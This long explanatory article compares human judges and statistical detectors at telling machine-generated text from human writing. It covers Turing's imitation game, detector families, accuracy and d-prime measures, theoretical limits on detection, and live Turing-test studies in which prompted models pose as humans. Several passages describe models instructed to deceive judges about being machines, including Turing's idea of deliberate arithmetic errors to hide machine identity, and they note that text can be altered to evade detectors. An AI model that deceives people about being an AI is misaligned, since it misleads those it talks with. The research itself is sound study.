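# Why human judges and statistical detectors disagree about machine-generated output

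## Two ways to test whether output looks human

Human readers and statistical programs often disagree about whether a machine wrote a text. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 403 Japanese adults, in which 45% recognised a human-written comment as human and 59% thought a human had written a comment by OpenAI's model o1. A program that counts grammatical patterns sorted 450 comments from the same collection with 99.8% accuracy.

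Members of the public wrote some of those comments to Japanese ministries, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, wrote the rest. Related systems now produce speech and pictures, so people also ask whether a person or a machine made those. There are two established ways to find out. In an *imitation test*, a judge tries to tell machine output from human output. The judge is usually a person, but researchers also use language models as judges, so it helps to specify "human judge" or "model judge" where the difference matters. A *detector* is a program that classifies output as human or machine using measurable properties, such as how often a text uses certain words. Imitation tests grew out of a philosophical thought experiment, while detectors grew out of authorship analysis and machine learning. Researchers measure success differently in the two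 fields, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Turing's game and the tests that followed

The best-known imitation test comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed it as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He began with a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out from typed answers which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. His standard was therefore the error rate in the first game, while later researchers adopted 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Later in the paper he has a man play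 against the machine, which is closer to how most people have since understood the test, with the interrogator trying to tell a human from a machine.

In one of Turing's sample answers, the witness takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes deliberately, because accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. He also predicts that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

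Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game in nearly this form. Each judge exchanged messages with both a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one who seemed human. The machine's *win rate* is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when instructed to adopt a particular persona. Without those instructions it won 36%, which meets Turing's forecast of at least 30% but is well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so whether that version passed depends on the standard.

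In a simpler version, the judge talks to a single partner, who may be a person or a machine. Turing also mentioned this form and compared it to an oral examination. The usual result is a *pass rate*, the share of conversations after which the judge says "human", which is easy to misread without the same rate for real people. In an earlier two-party study by Jones and Bergen, judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They called real people human 67% of the time, as Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) note in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Jones and Bergen give two reasons why the version with two partners should be harder for the machine. The judge can compare it directly with a real person instead of a remembered idea of one, and the judge knows that exactly one partner is human, so they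 can't call both human.

In many studies there is no conversation, and the judge labels a single finished item as human or machine. Some studies use a scale instead; the Japanese survey had seven steps from "extremely AI-like" to "extremely human-like". Rathi and colleagues call this a static test, because the judge sees only what the author wrote and cannot question the author about weak points. They add two variants. In a *displaced* test, a new judge reads the transcript of someone else's conversation, and in an *inverted* test, the judge is a language model. Static tests make worse contests, but they are closer to ordinary life, where most of what people read was not written in reply to them.

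The remaining format is a forced choice between two items. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed each judge a short story about a social situation and two correct answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Half the judges had to pick the human answer and half the machine's. The judge knows there is one of each, as in the three-party game, but here every judge of a given pair sees identical material, so researchers can give the same task to a human judge, a model judge and a detector.

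### Three families of detector

The first family consists of classifiers trained on labelled examples. A researcher collects texts known to be written by humans or machines, and a program learns a rule for telling them apart. Zaitsu and colleagues counted function words (particles, conjunctions, punctuation), pairs of neighbouring parts of speech, and phrase patterns with the content words masked out, so that the topic of a comment would matter little. Their classifier was a "random forest", in which a thousand decision trees vote. It trained on 449 comments and classified the one left out, and they repeated this for every comment. Other researchers take a language model that has already learned general features of text and train it further to give the right labels. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) found such classifiers nearly perfect on new text from the collection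 they were trained on.

A classifier learns whatever differences separate the human texts from the machine ones, and these may have little to do with style. Baidya and colleagues matched human and machine answers for length before training, because machine answers tend to be longer and a program could otherwise score well by counting words. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of scientific documents and found that in several, the human and machine texts differed in formatting left over from file conversion. On three collections, a simple formula using 27 superficial features beat every detector they tested.

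The second family computes a score from a language model's word probabilities. Such a model produces text one word (or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next word based on the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Most users adjust the probabilities before drawing. A setting called *temperature*, when below 1, makes likely words more likely, and a setting called *top-p* discards the least likely words. Baidya and colleagues generated some of their machine text with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, which are ordinary values. Suppose four words are possible, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Temperature 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to about 59%, 28%, 11% and 2%. Top-p 0.9 then keeps the smallest set of top words whose total reaches 90%, here the first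 three, and rescales them to about 60%, 29% and 11%, so the fourth word, which originally had a 5% chance, is never chosen.

Over hundreds of words this leaves a trace, because people do use the fourth word. The commonest way to measure it is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(wordᵢ | all earlier words) )

where n is the number of words and p is the probability that a scoring model assigns to each word in its place. A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. Low perplexity points to a machine. Baidya and colleagues found that this simple score, with no training on labelled texts, ranked a machine text as the more machine-like of a pair about 91% of the time. A refinement compares the text with slightly reworded versions of itself, on the theory that a machine's own wording sits at a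 local peak of probability and most changes lower it. The scoring model need not be the one that wrote the text. Rathi and colleagues cite work by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which a very small model did best overall and detected GPT-4's output with 90% accuracy.

The third family of detectors looks for a mark that the generator planted. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the generator uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary anew before each word and tends to choose words from the favoured part. If the favoured part is half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words, give or take seven, and a count of 140 would be very hard to explain by chance. A reader without the key notices nothing. Baidya and colleagues observe that the method needs the cooperation of whoever provides the model. A planted mark is also evidence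 of where a text came from, whether or not the text resembles human writing.

### Measures of success

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right. It depends on the mix of material. A judge who always answers "human" is right half the time on an even mix and 90% of the time when nine items in ten are human. Two other rates don't depend on the mix, because each covers only one source. The *true positive rate* is the share of machine-made items that the judge or detector correctly flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags. The Japanese program flagged all 350 machine comments and one of the 100 human ones, so its rates were 100% and 1%. The survey respondents flagged the seven machine comments 44% of the time overall and the single human comment 48% of the time. (The paper's text gives 31.5% as the share who recognised the human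 comment, but its table gives 45.2%, with the rest undecided.) With only one human comment in the survey, the 48% may reflect that comment more than the readers.

The share of machine items a judge catches and the share of human items the judge wrongly flags mean little unless they are read together. A judge who answers "human" 70% of the time whatever the source catches 30% of machine items and wrongly flags 30% of human ones. One could truthfully report that machine text "fooled" this judge 70% of the time, although the judge cannot tell machine text from human text.

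*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", separates the ability to tell two sources apart from any such leaning:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.3) ≈ −0.52. For the judge just described, d′ = −0.52 − (−0.52) = 0, which is chance. A judge who flags 69% of machine items and 31% of human ones has a d′ of about 1. So does a more cautious judge who flags 50% and 16%. The cautious judge wrongly flags fewer human items and misses more machine ones, but is equally good at telling them apart. d′ can also be negative. When the task was to pick the human answer, GPT-4 as a judge in the study by Zhao and colleagues scored −1.11, which means it could tell the answers apart but tended to label them the wrong way round.

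Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which to flag a text. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human text. The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures performance without a chosen threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random machine item as more machine-like than a random human item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The trained classifiers that Baidya and colleagues tested reached at least 0.994 on familiar material. But a teacher who can tolerate one false accusation per two hundred human-written texts needs to know the true positive rate, the share of machine text caught, at that threshold, and a high AUC does not guarantee that this rate is high.

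AUC equals the detector's accuracy in a forced choice between one machine item and one human item. It can therefore be compared with human accuracy in a forced choice, but not with human accuracy on single items, which is a harder task. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, an unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 gets about 69% of single items right and 76% of pairs. For this reason, textbooks divide the d′ from a forced choice by √2 before comparing it with a single-item d′. Zhao and colleagues do not divide by √2, so their values are about 1.4 times what single-item values would be.

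### "Is this good?" and "is this human?"

All these measures are valid only if the judge was trying to identify the source. Researchers often ask readers something else, such as which of two passages they prefer, and then report the answer as evidence of whether people can tell machine writing from human writing. The answer does not show this, because a reader may prefer a poem while knowing that a machine wrote it.

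Literary prizes separate the question of whether a text is good from the question of who or what wrote it more clearly than many experiments do. The Hoshi award in Japan permits the use of AI, and three of its four winners in the general division in 2026 had used some, according to Yu in *Award-Winning AI Literature*, though one apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. The jury was choosing good stories, as was the jury of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing when it picked a story by the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza. The question of source arose afterwards, when The Atlantic reported that the detector Pangram had marked nearly the whole story as machine-made. The organisers upheld the award after interviewing the author and analysing his drafts, according to Mutsaka (2026) in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*.

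Readers' judgements of source and quality affect each other. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors for Russian, cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which the label "AI" affected readers' evaluations more than the text did. Perceived quality also affects judgements of source. Respondents to the Japanese survey who explained their "machine" verdicts mentioned unnatural phrasing, odd word endings and punctuation, much the same things an editor would complain about. Zaitsu and colleagues suspect that respondents so often judged o1's comment human because it was fluent and polished.

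## What the best possible judge could tell

The Japanese readers could barely tell ministry comments by people from comments by machines, while a program that counted grammatical patterns was almost always right. To see how both can be true of the same material, imagine a judge who knows, for every possible item x, how often people produce it, written p_ref(x), and how often the machine does, written p_model(x). The human frequencies together form the *reference distribution*, against which the judge compares the machine's. No real judge knows all this, but we can calculate how often such a judge would be right, and no other judge can do better.

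### The optimal judge

Suppose that half the items come from each source. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person produced item x is

P(human | x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_model(x))

This is above one half exactly when p_ref(x) is larger than p_model(x). The best policy is therefore to answer "human" when the item is more probable under the reference distribution than under the model, and "machine" otherwise, as Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, show. (If the mix is uneven, the judge first multiplies each probability by that source's share of the items.)

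Suppose people choose the four words in the earlier example of temperature and top-p 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time, and the machine, with its adjusted settings, chooses them 60%, 29%, 11% and 0% of the time. Only the first word is more probable from the machine, so the optimal judge answers "machine" for that word and "human" for the other three. The judge is right for 60% of the machine's words and 50% of the human ones, or 55% overall.

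The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions condenses this comparison into one number:

TV = ½ × Σ |p_ref(x) − p_model(x)|

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no item in common. For the four words the differences are 10, 1, 4 and 5 percentage points, so TV is 0.10. The optimal judge's accuracy is always

accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

which gives 55% here. To see why, consider what a judge gains from each item. Item x turns up from a person with probability ½p_ref(x) and from the machine with probability ½p_model(x), and by answering "human" or "machine" the judge is right in one of those cases and wrong in the other. The optimal judge always takes the larger, so its accuracy is half the sum of the larger values. The larger of two numbers a and b equals ½(a + b + |a − b|). Summed over all items and halved, the a + b part comes to ½ and the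 rest to ½TV.

No judge can beat this rule, because it already picks the more likely source for every item, and a judge who guesses will sometimes pick the less likely one. Schnell (2026) notes in *Who Wrote This?* that the overlap is a property of the experiment, however ingenious the classifier. Perfect accuracy would require people never to write anything the machine might write. A judge's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV), so its two error rates must add up to at least 1 − TV.

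### Judges who see only part of the evidence

A judge who uses only some features of an item can't do better than the optimal judge, because someone who saw the whole item could follow the same rule, and the optimal judge does at least as well as any such rule. Usually a partial view lowers the best possible accuracy. Suppose a judge can't tell the first of the four words from the fourth, or the second from the third. People choose the first or fourth word 55% of the time and the machine 60%, so the best possible accuracy drops from 55% to 52.5%. The machine chooses the first word more often than people do and the fourth less often, and these differences partly cancel when the two words are grouped together.

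A judge's success and failure are therefore very different as evidence. Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that if a judge reaches accuracy a on an even mix, the TV distance must be at least 2a − 1. The Japanese program flagged all the machine comments and 1% of the human ones, so the distance in that collection is about 0.99, subject to sampling error. The survey respondents flagged the human comment slightly more often than the machine ones, but this tells us nothing about the distance, because they might have answered the same way if the two sources had been identical. Hashimoto and colleagues draw the same lesson for people who build language models, which is that a test on partial features may expose a bad model but "cannot certify that it is good".

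A judge who is reliably wrong, as GPT-4 was in the study by Zhao and colleagues, has still detected a difference. But success only proves that the two collections the judge saw differ, and the difference may be leftover formatting. The test also has to use items the judge hasn't seen before, or a program could score well from memory.

A judge can fail for two reasons. In a *failure of encoding*, the output carries no information about its source, so every other judge will fail too. In a *failure of readout*, the output carries that information, but the judge doesn't use it correctly.

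### Differences that readers cannot notice

The optimal judge needs to know how likely a person is to write each item and how likely the model is to write it. People can estimate the first fairly well. When Hashimoto and colleagues had 20 crowd workers rate how typical each sentence was, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the sentence's actual frequency on Reddit. People have much less idea what a given model writes, and especially what it doesn't write.

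Human judges are therefore good at catching items that no person would produce. One summarising program in the same paper wrote a headline about two vaccines that were "effective against go-it-alone study says", which readers can reject without knowing anything about the program. But they can't tell from the text alone when a person has written something the program would rarely produce. A journalist had written that a football team would "shake up" its "front office", a phrase the program would almost never have produced at a low temperature. Only a judge who knew this could treat the headline as strong evidence of a human author.

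Suppose that people choose among 1,000 sentences with equal probability, and that a model always produces the same one. Since that sentence is as typical of people as any other, a reader who sees one item at a time and knows only how people write will answer "human" every time and score 50%, the same as against a perfect imitation. A judge who also knew the model would answer "machine" for that sentence and "human" for the other 999. This judge would be wrong only when a person wrote the model's sentence, and so would be right 99.95% of the time.

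Readers would notice the repetition if they saw a batch of the model's output at once. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, retell a case from The New York Times in which two professors asked their students to admit to forbidden use of language models. An unusually large number of the replies contained the words "sincerely apologize". A contrite student might have written any one of those emails. Imitation tests mostly show the judge one text or one conversation at a time, which hides this kind of evidence.

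Detectors can have the opposite weakness. Perplexity uses the model's probabilities but not the human ones. Schnell notes that people also write predictable prose, for instance in a second language or a technical field, and perplexity can't separate their writing from a machine's. A classifier trained on labelled examples from both sources learns something about both sets of probabilities.

### What more text does

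The machine often writes the same things as people, but at slightly different rates. Suppose a feature, such as a certain kind of conjunction, appears in 60% of machine sentences and 40% of human ones, and the sources differ in no other way. The total variation distance (TV) for a single sentence is then 0.20, and the best policy is to answer "machine" when the feature is present and "human" when it is absent, which is right 60% of the time.

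With 25 sentences from one source, the judge can count how many contain the feature. On average, 15 will if the source is a machine and 10 if it is a person. If the sentences are independent, a judge who answers "machine" whenever the count is 13 or more will be right about 85% of the time. With 101 sentences and a threshold of 51, accuracy rises to about 98%, even though the feature is no more noticeable in any one sentence. A program can easily keep such a count, but a person reading for meaning probably doesn't, and would have to know which feature to count. Smaller differences require far more text. If the rates were 51% and 49%, it would take roughly 10,000 sentences to reach 98%.

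The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If each author either uses the feature in every sentence or never uses it, sentences after the first add no information, and accuracy stays at 60%. Real documents fall between full independence and full dependence, because sentences by one writer on one topic resemble each other. Experiments do show large gains from more text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two texts from the same source instead of one. The machine texts came from GPT-2, an early model whose output was easier to detect than that of its successors.

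A judge can also get better evidence by asking questions. The limit of (1 + TV)/2 still applies, with whole transcripts as the items, but the questioner influences which transcripts are likely. Schnell's ideal interrogator uses the answers so far to choose each new question, making the distance between human and machine transcripts as large as possible. A judge reading a finished essay cannot increase the distance this way.

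### Judges with limited time

The optimal judge has to know two probabilities for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words, so nobody could list all these probabilities. There may therefore be a difference that no judge could detect in a reasonable time.

Cryptographers have described this situation precisely. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) asked what it means for an encrypted message to reveal nothing about its contents. Suppose a sender encrypts either "yes" or "no", adding randomness so that the same message looks different each time. No encryption of "yes" can also be an encryption of "no", or the recipient couldn't decode it, so TV is 1 and a judge with unlimited time would always be right. Goldwasser and Micali therefore considered only adversaries with limited computing power. They proved that such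 an adversary can learn essentially nothing about the message from its encryption, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is hard.

This work led to the general notion of *computational indistinguishability*. TV is the largest gap that any judge can achieve between the rate of answering "machine" for one source and the rate for the other. Computational indistinguishability considers only judges whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if, for every such judge, the gap shrinks faster than one over any power of the key length. The definition doesn't apply directly to a person reading an essay, because it describes what happens as keys grow without limit. But it shows that calling two sources "indistinguishable" is incomplete without saying which judges are meant, since a program can easily detect some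 machine text that hurried readers can't tell from human text.

A computer's "random" choices usually come from a generator that expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long random-looking sequence. For a given prompt, a model with a 64-bit seed can therefore produce at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ different texts, such a tiny fraction of all possible texts that a person would almost never write one of them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who had proposed the planted marks, argued from this that the total variation distance between human and machine text is nearly 1. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues accepted that the difference exists but replied that no efficient detector could exploit it without knowing the seed. They define a "computational total variation distance" that counts only what efficient detectors can find, and prove that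 it is at most negligibly larger than the distance for a model with truly random choices.

### Whether detection must become impossible

That exchange belonged to a larger dispute over whether detection is bound to fail as models improve. It began in the spring of 2023 with two papers from the University of Maryland, less than a month apart. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that for any detector

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

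At a distance of 0.2 between the human and machine distributions, for example, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. Catching 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of human ones requires a distance of at least 0.89. Nobody seriously disputes this mathematics. The conclusion that detection gets steadily harder also depends on the assumption, which the paper states openly, that more advanced models come closer to the human distribution.

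They support this with two experiments. In one, small neural networks learned an artificial language of three-word sequences whose true probabilities the researchers knew, and larger networks matched those probabilities more closely. In the other, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with the web text it was meant to imitate. The exact distance can't be computed for real text, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each word (or piece of a word) with the label of its group. The distance between the label sequences fell as the models grew. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels keep only some of the information in the text. The distance between label sequences is therefore only a lower limit on the real distance, and it can fall while the real distance stays close to 1.

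*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) defends the assumption by arguing that convergence is the goal of training, which would make detection a "transient phenomenon". The argument uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL), the average logarithm of the ratio between human and model probabilities on human text. TV is at most √(KL/2), so if training drives KL to zero, TV must go to zero too. But the KL of a text adds up over its words. A model whose perplexity on human text is only 1% above the lowest possible has a KL of about 0.01 per word, or 5 for a 500-word essay. The formula then limits TV only to 1.6, which rules nothing out because TV can't exceed 1. To guarantee a TV of 0.1 or less for the essay, the perplexity would have to be within about 0.004% of the optimum. Imitation also isn't the only goal of training. Chakraborty and colleagues observe that a model built to help people write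 may well write differently from them, and better.

So far the distance between human and machine text hasn't become small, at least for ordinary use of these models. Ren and colleagues took scientific abstracts from 2010 to 2025 and had eleven language models write machine versions. They found the two kinds of text almost perfectly separable, even a single sentence at a time, whenever they could train a classifier on matching material. They checked that differences in length didn't explain this. Even text altered to get past a particular detector stayed separable for a classifier trained on such text. The two distributions were therefore not close in these collections, contrary to what Soheil Feizi, one of Sadasivan's co-authors, had said in the University of Maryland's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* (2023). He had said that nobody could ever reliably attribute a random sentence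 because the distributions are so close. Ren and colleagues warn that human and machine writing may still converge.

Chakraborty and colleagues asked what happens if the distance, δ, is small but not zero. There is then some set of texts that the machine produces more often than people do, by a margin of δ. Given n independent samples from one source, a judge can count how many fall in that set and compare the count with a threshold halfway between the two expected values, as with the conjunctions. The probability of error is at most exp(−nδ²/2). If δ is 0.1, a thousand samples are enough for 99% accuracy, and if δ is 0.01, a hundred thousand are. A number of samples proportional to 1/δ² is enough, so detection is possible for any distance above zero. The paper also covers samples that partly depend on one another, in which case the judge needs more.

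The result assumes that many samples are available, that they all come from the same source, and that the judge knows what to count. Its motivating example is a Twitter account with a long history of posts. Sadasivan and colleagues object that a teacher can't ask a student for a large pile of essays, that the sentences of one document are correlated, and that a person may write some of a bot's posts. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, instead calls the impossibility result too pessimistic because it leaves out the number and length of the texts. The impossibility theorem holds for items of any length, including a whole archive, but the assumption of a small distance becomes harder to satisfy as the items get longer.

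The two theorems are compatible, as Schnell says. Every detector ends up guessing if the distance shrinks to zero while the amount of text stays fixed. If the distance is fixed and the amount of text grows, the best detector ends up nearly perfect, provided the samples are independent enough. In practice, the result depends on whether the distance shrinks faster than the amount of text grows. A tenfold drop in the distance per sample can require up to a hundred times as much text to make up for it. An investigator of spam accounts may have that much, but a teacher with one essay doesn't.

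Both papers also treat human writing as a single known distribution. Garland argues that this is wrong for a university, where every student writes differently and the assessor doesn't know how a given student writes. If no student may face more than a 1% risk of a false accusation, the detector's true positive rate can be at most 1% plus the distance between the machine's writing and that of the student who writes most like it. If that distance is 0.05, the detector catches at most 6% of machine-written essays. The 0.05 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this distance for real students. The limit would hold even if language models never improved again, but it applies to a judge who has only a single text. The student's earlier work would change the calculation, because the assessor would then know which human distribution to compare the essay with.

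## Live conversation tests with human judges

An assessor who doubts an essay can question the student, and in a live imitation test every judge has that advantage. For a while it was enough. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 side by side and then said which was which. The judges were right every time. (The paper dates from 2022 but the model from November 2023, so this experiment must have come in with a revision.)

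The perfect score comes from ten conversations among twenty people, with an average of 2.5 exchanges each. In three, the person pretended to be a machine while the machine had instructions to be honest about what it was. In the other seven, GPT-3.5 posed as a person. Judges who are right only 65% of the time would get all seven right about once in twenty attempts, so the real accuracy of the judges in this test may have been well below 100%.

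Zhang and colleagues list several ways the set-up helped the judges. The judges could choose any topic, including family and age, and GPT-3.5 expressed emotions and values poorly even though it had a made-up life story to draw on. It also handled jargon that most people don't know, and it sometimes refused a question, saying it was an AI program. The human players typed on phones, so their answers differed from the machine's in length and speed, even though the researchers had limited the length of the machine's answers and delayed them. When one judge asked both players to name a project they had done with AI, the person wrote "Object recognition" and the machine wrote a full sentence about analysing neural data.

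In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues added 188 trials with 28 people and a different model, Llama 3 70B, with its safeguards switched off. This time the judges made mistakes, at least in conversations of up to eight exchanges, but they did better as conversations got longer. Some of their earlier success may therefore have come from the refusals, but we can't tell how much because the model changed too.

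### The test that GPT-4.5 passed

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe in full the split-screen test in which GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, and add a longer version of the test. They note that judges in earlier three-party tests caught older models more than 90% of the time.

Two groups took part in the five-minute test: 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of 21, and 158 people with an average age of 39 from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human *witness* (the judge questions two witnesses, one human and one machine). Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the machine's replies arrived after a delay that depended on their length. Across the 1,023 games, the median length was eight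 messages and 4.2 minutes.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For comparison, they also tested the older OpenAI model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. Some versions had instructions to adopt a persona. The table gives each machine's win rate.

| Machine witness | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
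| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Jones and Bergen preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. A machine would pass if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. This criterion is lenient because a machine can also meet it when the sample is small or the judges aren't paying attention. They included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention, and both groups identified it as a machine far more often than chance.

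One of the results is still uncertain because the sample was small. Llama with the persona won 49 of its 108 games against students, which counts as a pass under the lenient criterion. But a simple calculation that treats the games as independent gives a true win rate between about 36% and 55%, so the students may have been right as much as 64% of the time. GPT-4.5's pass with the persona doesn't depend on that criterion, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

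### Persona, time, judges and rivals

The persona was a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, the models still had instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with recent news and the information that the human players had received. But the students beat both models comfortably, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

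Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. This shouldn't have inflated the 73%, since they measured it in new games, but it means the figure is for a well-instructed model. They argue that a machine that passes with instructions has still passed, because every program needs instructions and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. That seems right if the question is whether a machine can pass at all. The 36% and 38% are better guides to how often an ordinary chatbot would pass, though even those come from models instructed to pose as human.

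Five minutes is short, though it is the length Turing suggested. Jones and Bergen also preregistered a longer version, in which 205 people recruited from Prolific played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, only just significantly above 50%, and Llama won 56%.

Judges given three times as long still couldn't pick out the machine. They may have done slightly better than before, since Llama's win rate against people from Prolific had been higher in the short games, at 65%, but the difference is within the range of chance. OpenAI's systems can't be compared this way because the model changed. The longer test also left out students, who had been the better judges. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more might be harder for the machines.

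The judges had no training and were not told after a round whether they had been right. Students took part for course credit and the Prolific workers for pay. Jones and Bergen suggest that rewarding accuracy might make judges more discerning, and they also propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology. Their own judges did not do consistently better if they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often.

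Zhang and colleagues offer little evidence about expertise and practice, and all of it comes from static tests. Thirty-three AI experts recognised machine output more often than other people, but were no better at recognising human output. A short round of practice with feedback produced no significant improvement. Neither result shows how well experts would do if they could ask questions.

A machine's win rate also depends on the people it competes against. In this test they were other students and other Prolific workers, who had no persona to play. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had received instructions to act as an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Witnesses with more practice, or more at stake, might also find better ways to prove they are human. The students could ask each other about campus slang or places to eat, which may be why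 they judged better than the Prolific workers. They still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games.

### What the judges asked

Judges used small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% of games they asked outright whether the witness was human, and in 13% they tested whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or what the game's screen looked like. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing imagined.

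Judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so a good answer to a question about such experiences proves little.

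Students asked more questions about logic and mathematics, and Prolific workers asked more about emotions. This difference doesn't seem to explain why the students did better, because they were more accurate than the workers with all but one of the strategies.

When judges explained their verdicts, 27% of the reasons concerned style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase, and 23% concerned the flow of the conversation. Many judges said they could just tell. Judges were more often right when they cited gaps in a witness's knowledge or how directly the witness dealt with questions. One judge correctly identified a witness as human because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". Turing had expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that its accuracy wouldn't give it away.

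### Why a win rate above 50% is possible

If a machine imitated people perfectly, judges would be guessing and would pick it as the human in about half the games. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of games, so they were responding to a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges can't observe humanness directly. They have to ask which witness better fits their idea of how people write, or which seems less like a stereotypical chatbot, and a machine can fit those ideas better than a real person does. This occasionally helped ELIZA too, when some judges chose it as the human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI.

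Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can differ measurably from people without failing a test of indistinguishability, because people differ from each other in the same way. If one sociable student played 250 games against other students, that student might also win well over half. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate therefore shows that it differed from the average human witness, but not that its conversation fell outside the human range. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test has become a measure of how humanlike a system seems, and that intelligence is only one part of that.

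### What detectors find in the transcripts

In 2024, Rathi and colleagues gave new judges the transcripts of 500 conversations from an earlier two-party live test. The original judges had been right in 64.8% of them. The 109 students who read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time, and GPT-4, also acting as a judge, was right 36.4% of the time. The students judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 78% of the time, but judged real people to be human only 58% of the time.

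The original judges came from social media, so they may have differed from the students in ability. But the students did about as well as the original judges on real people and on ELIZA, and worse only on language models, which fits the idea that being unable to ask questions hurt their accuracy. The students were also less accurate on longer transcripts. The original judges could stop as soon as they felt sure, so the short conversations may have contained the clearest giveaways.

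Rathi and colleagues also tried two detectors on the witnesses' messages. One, which used average word probability, was right 62% of the time. The other, which compared each message with slightly altered versions of itself, was right 69% of the time, more often than the live judges. Both figures overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on those same transcripts. The word-probability detector was right only 47% of the time on the best GPT-4 witness.

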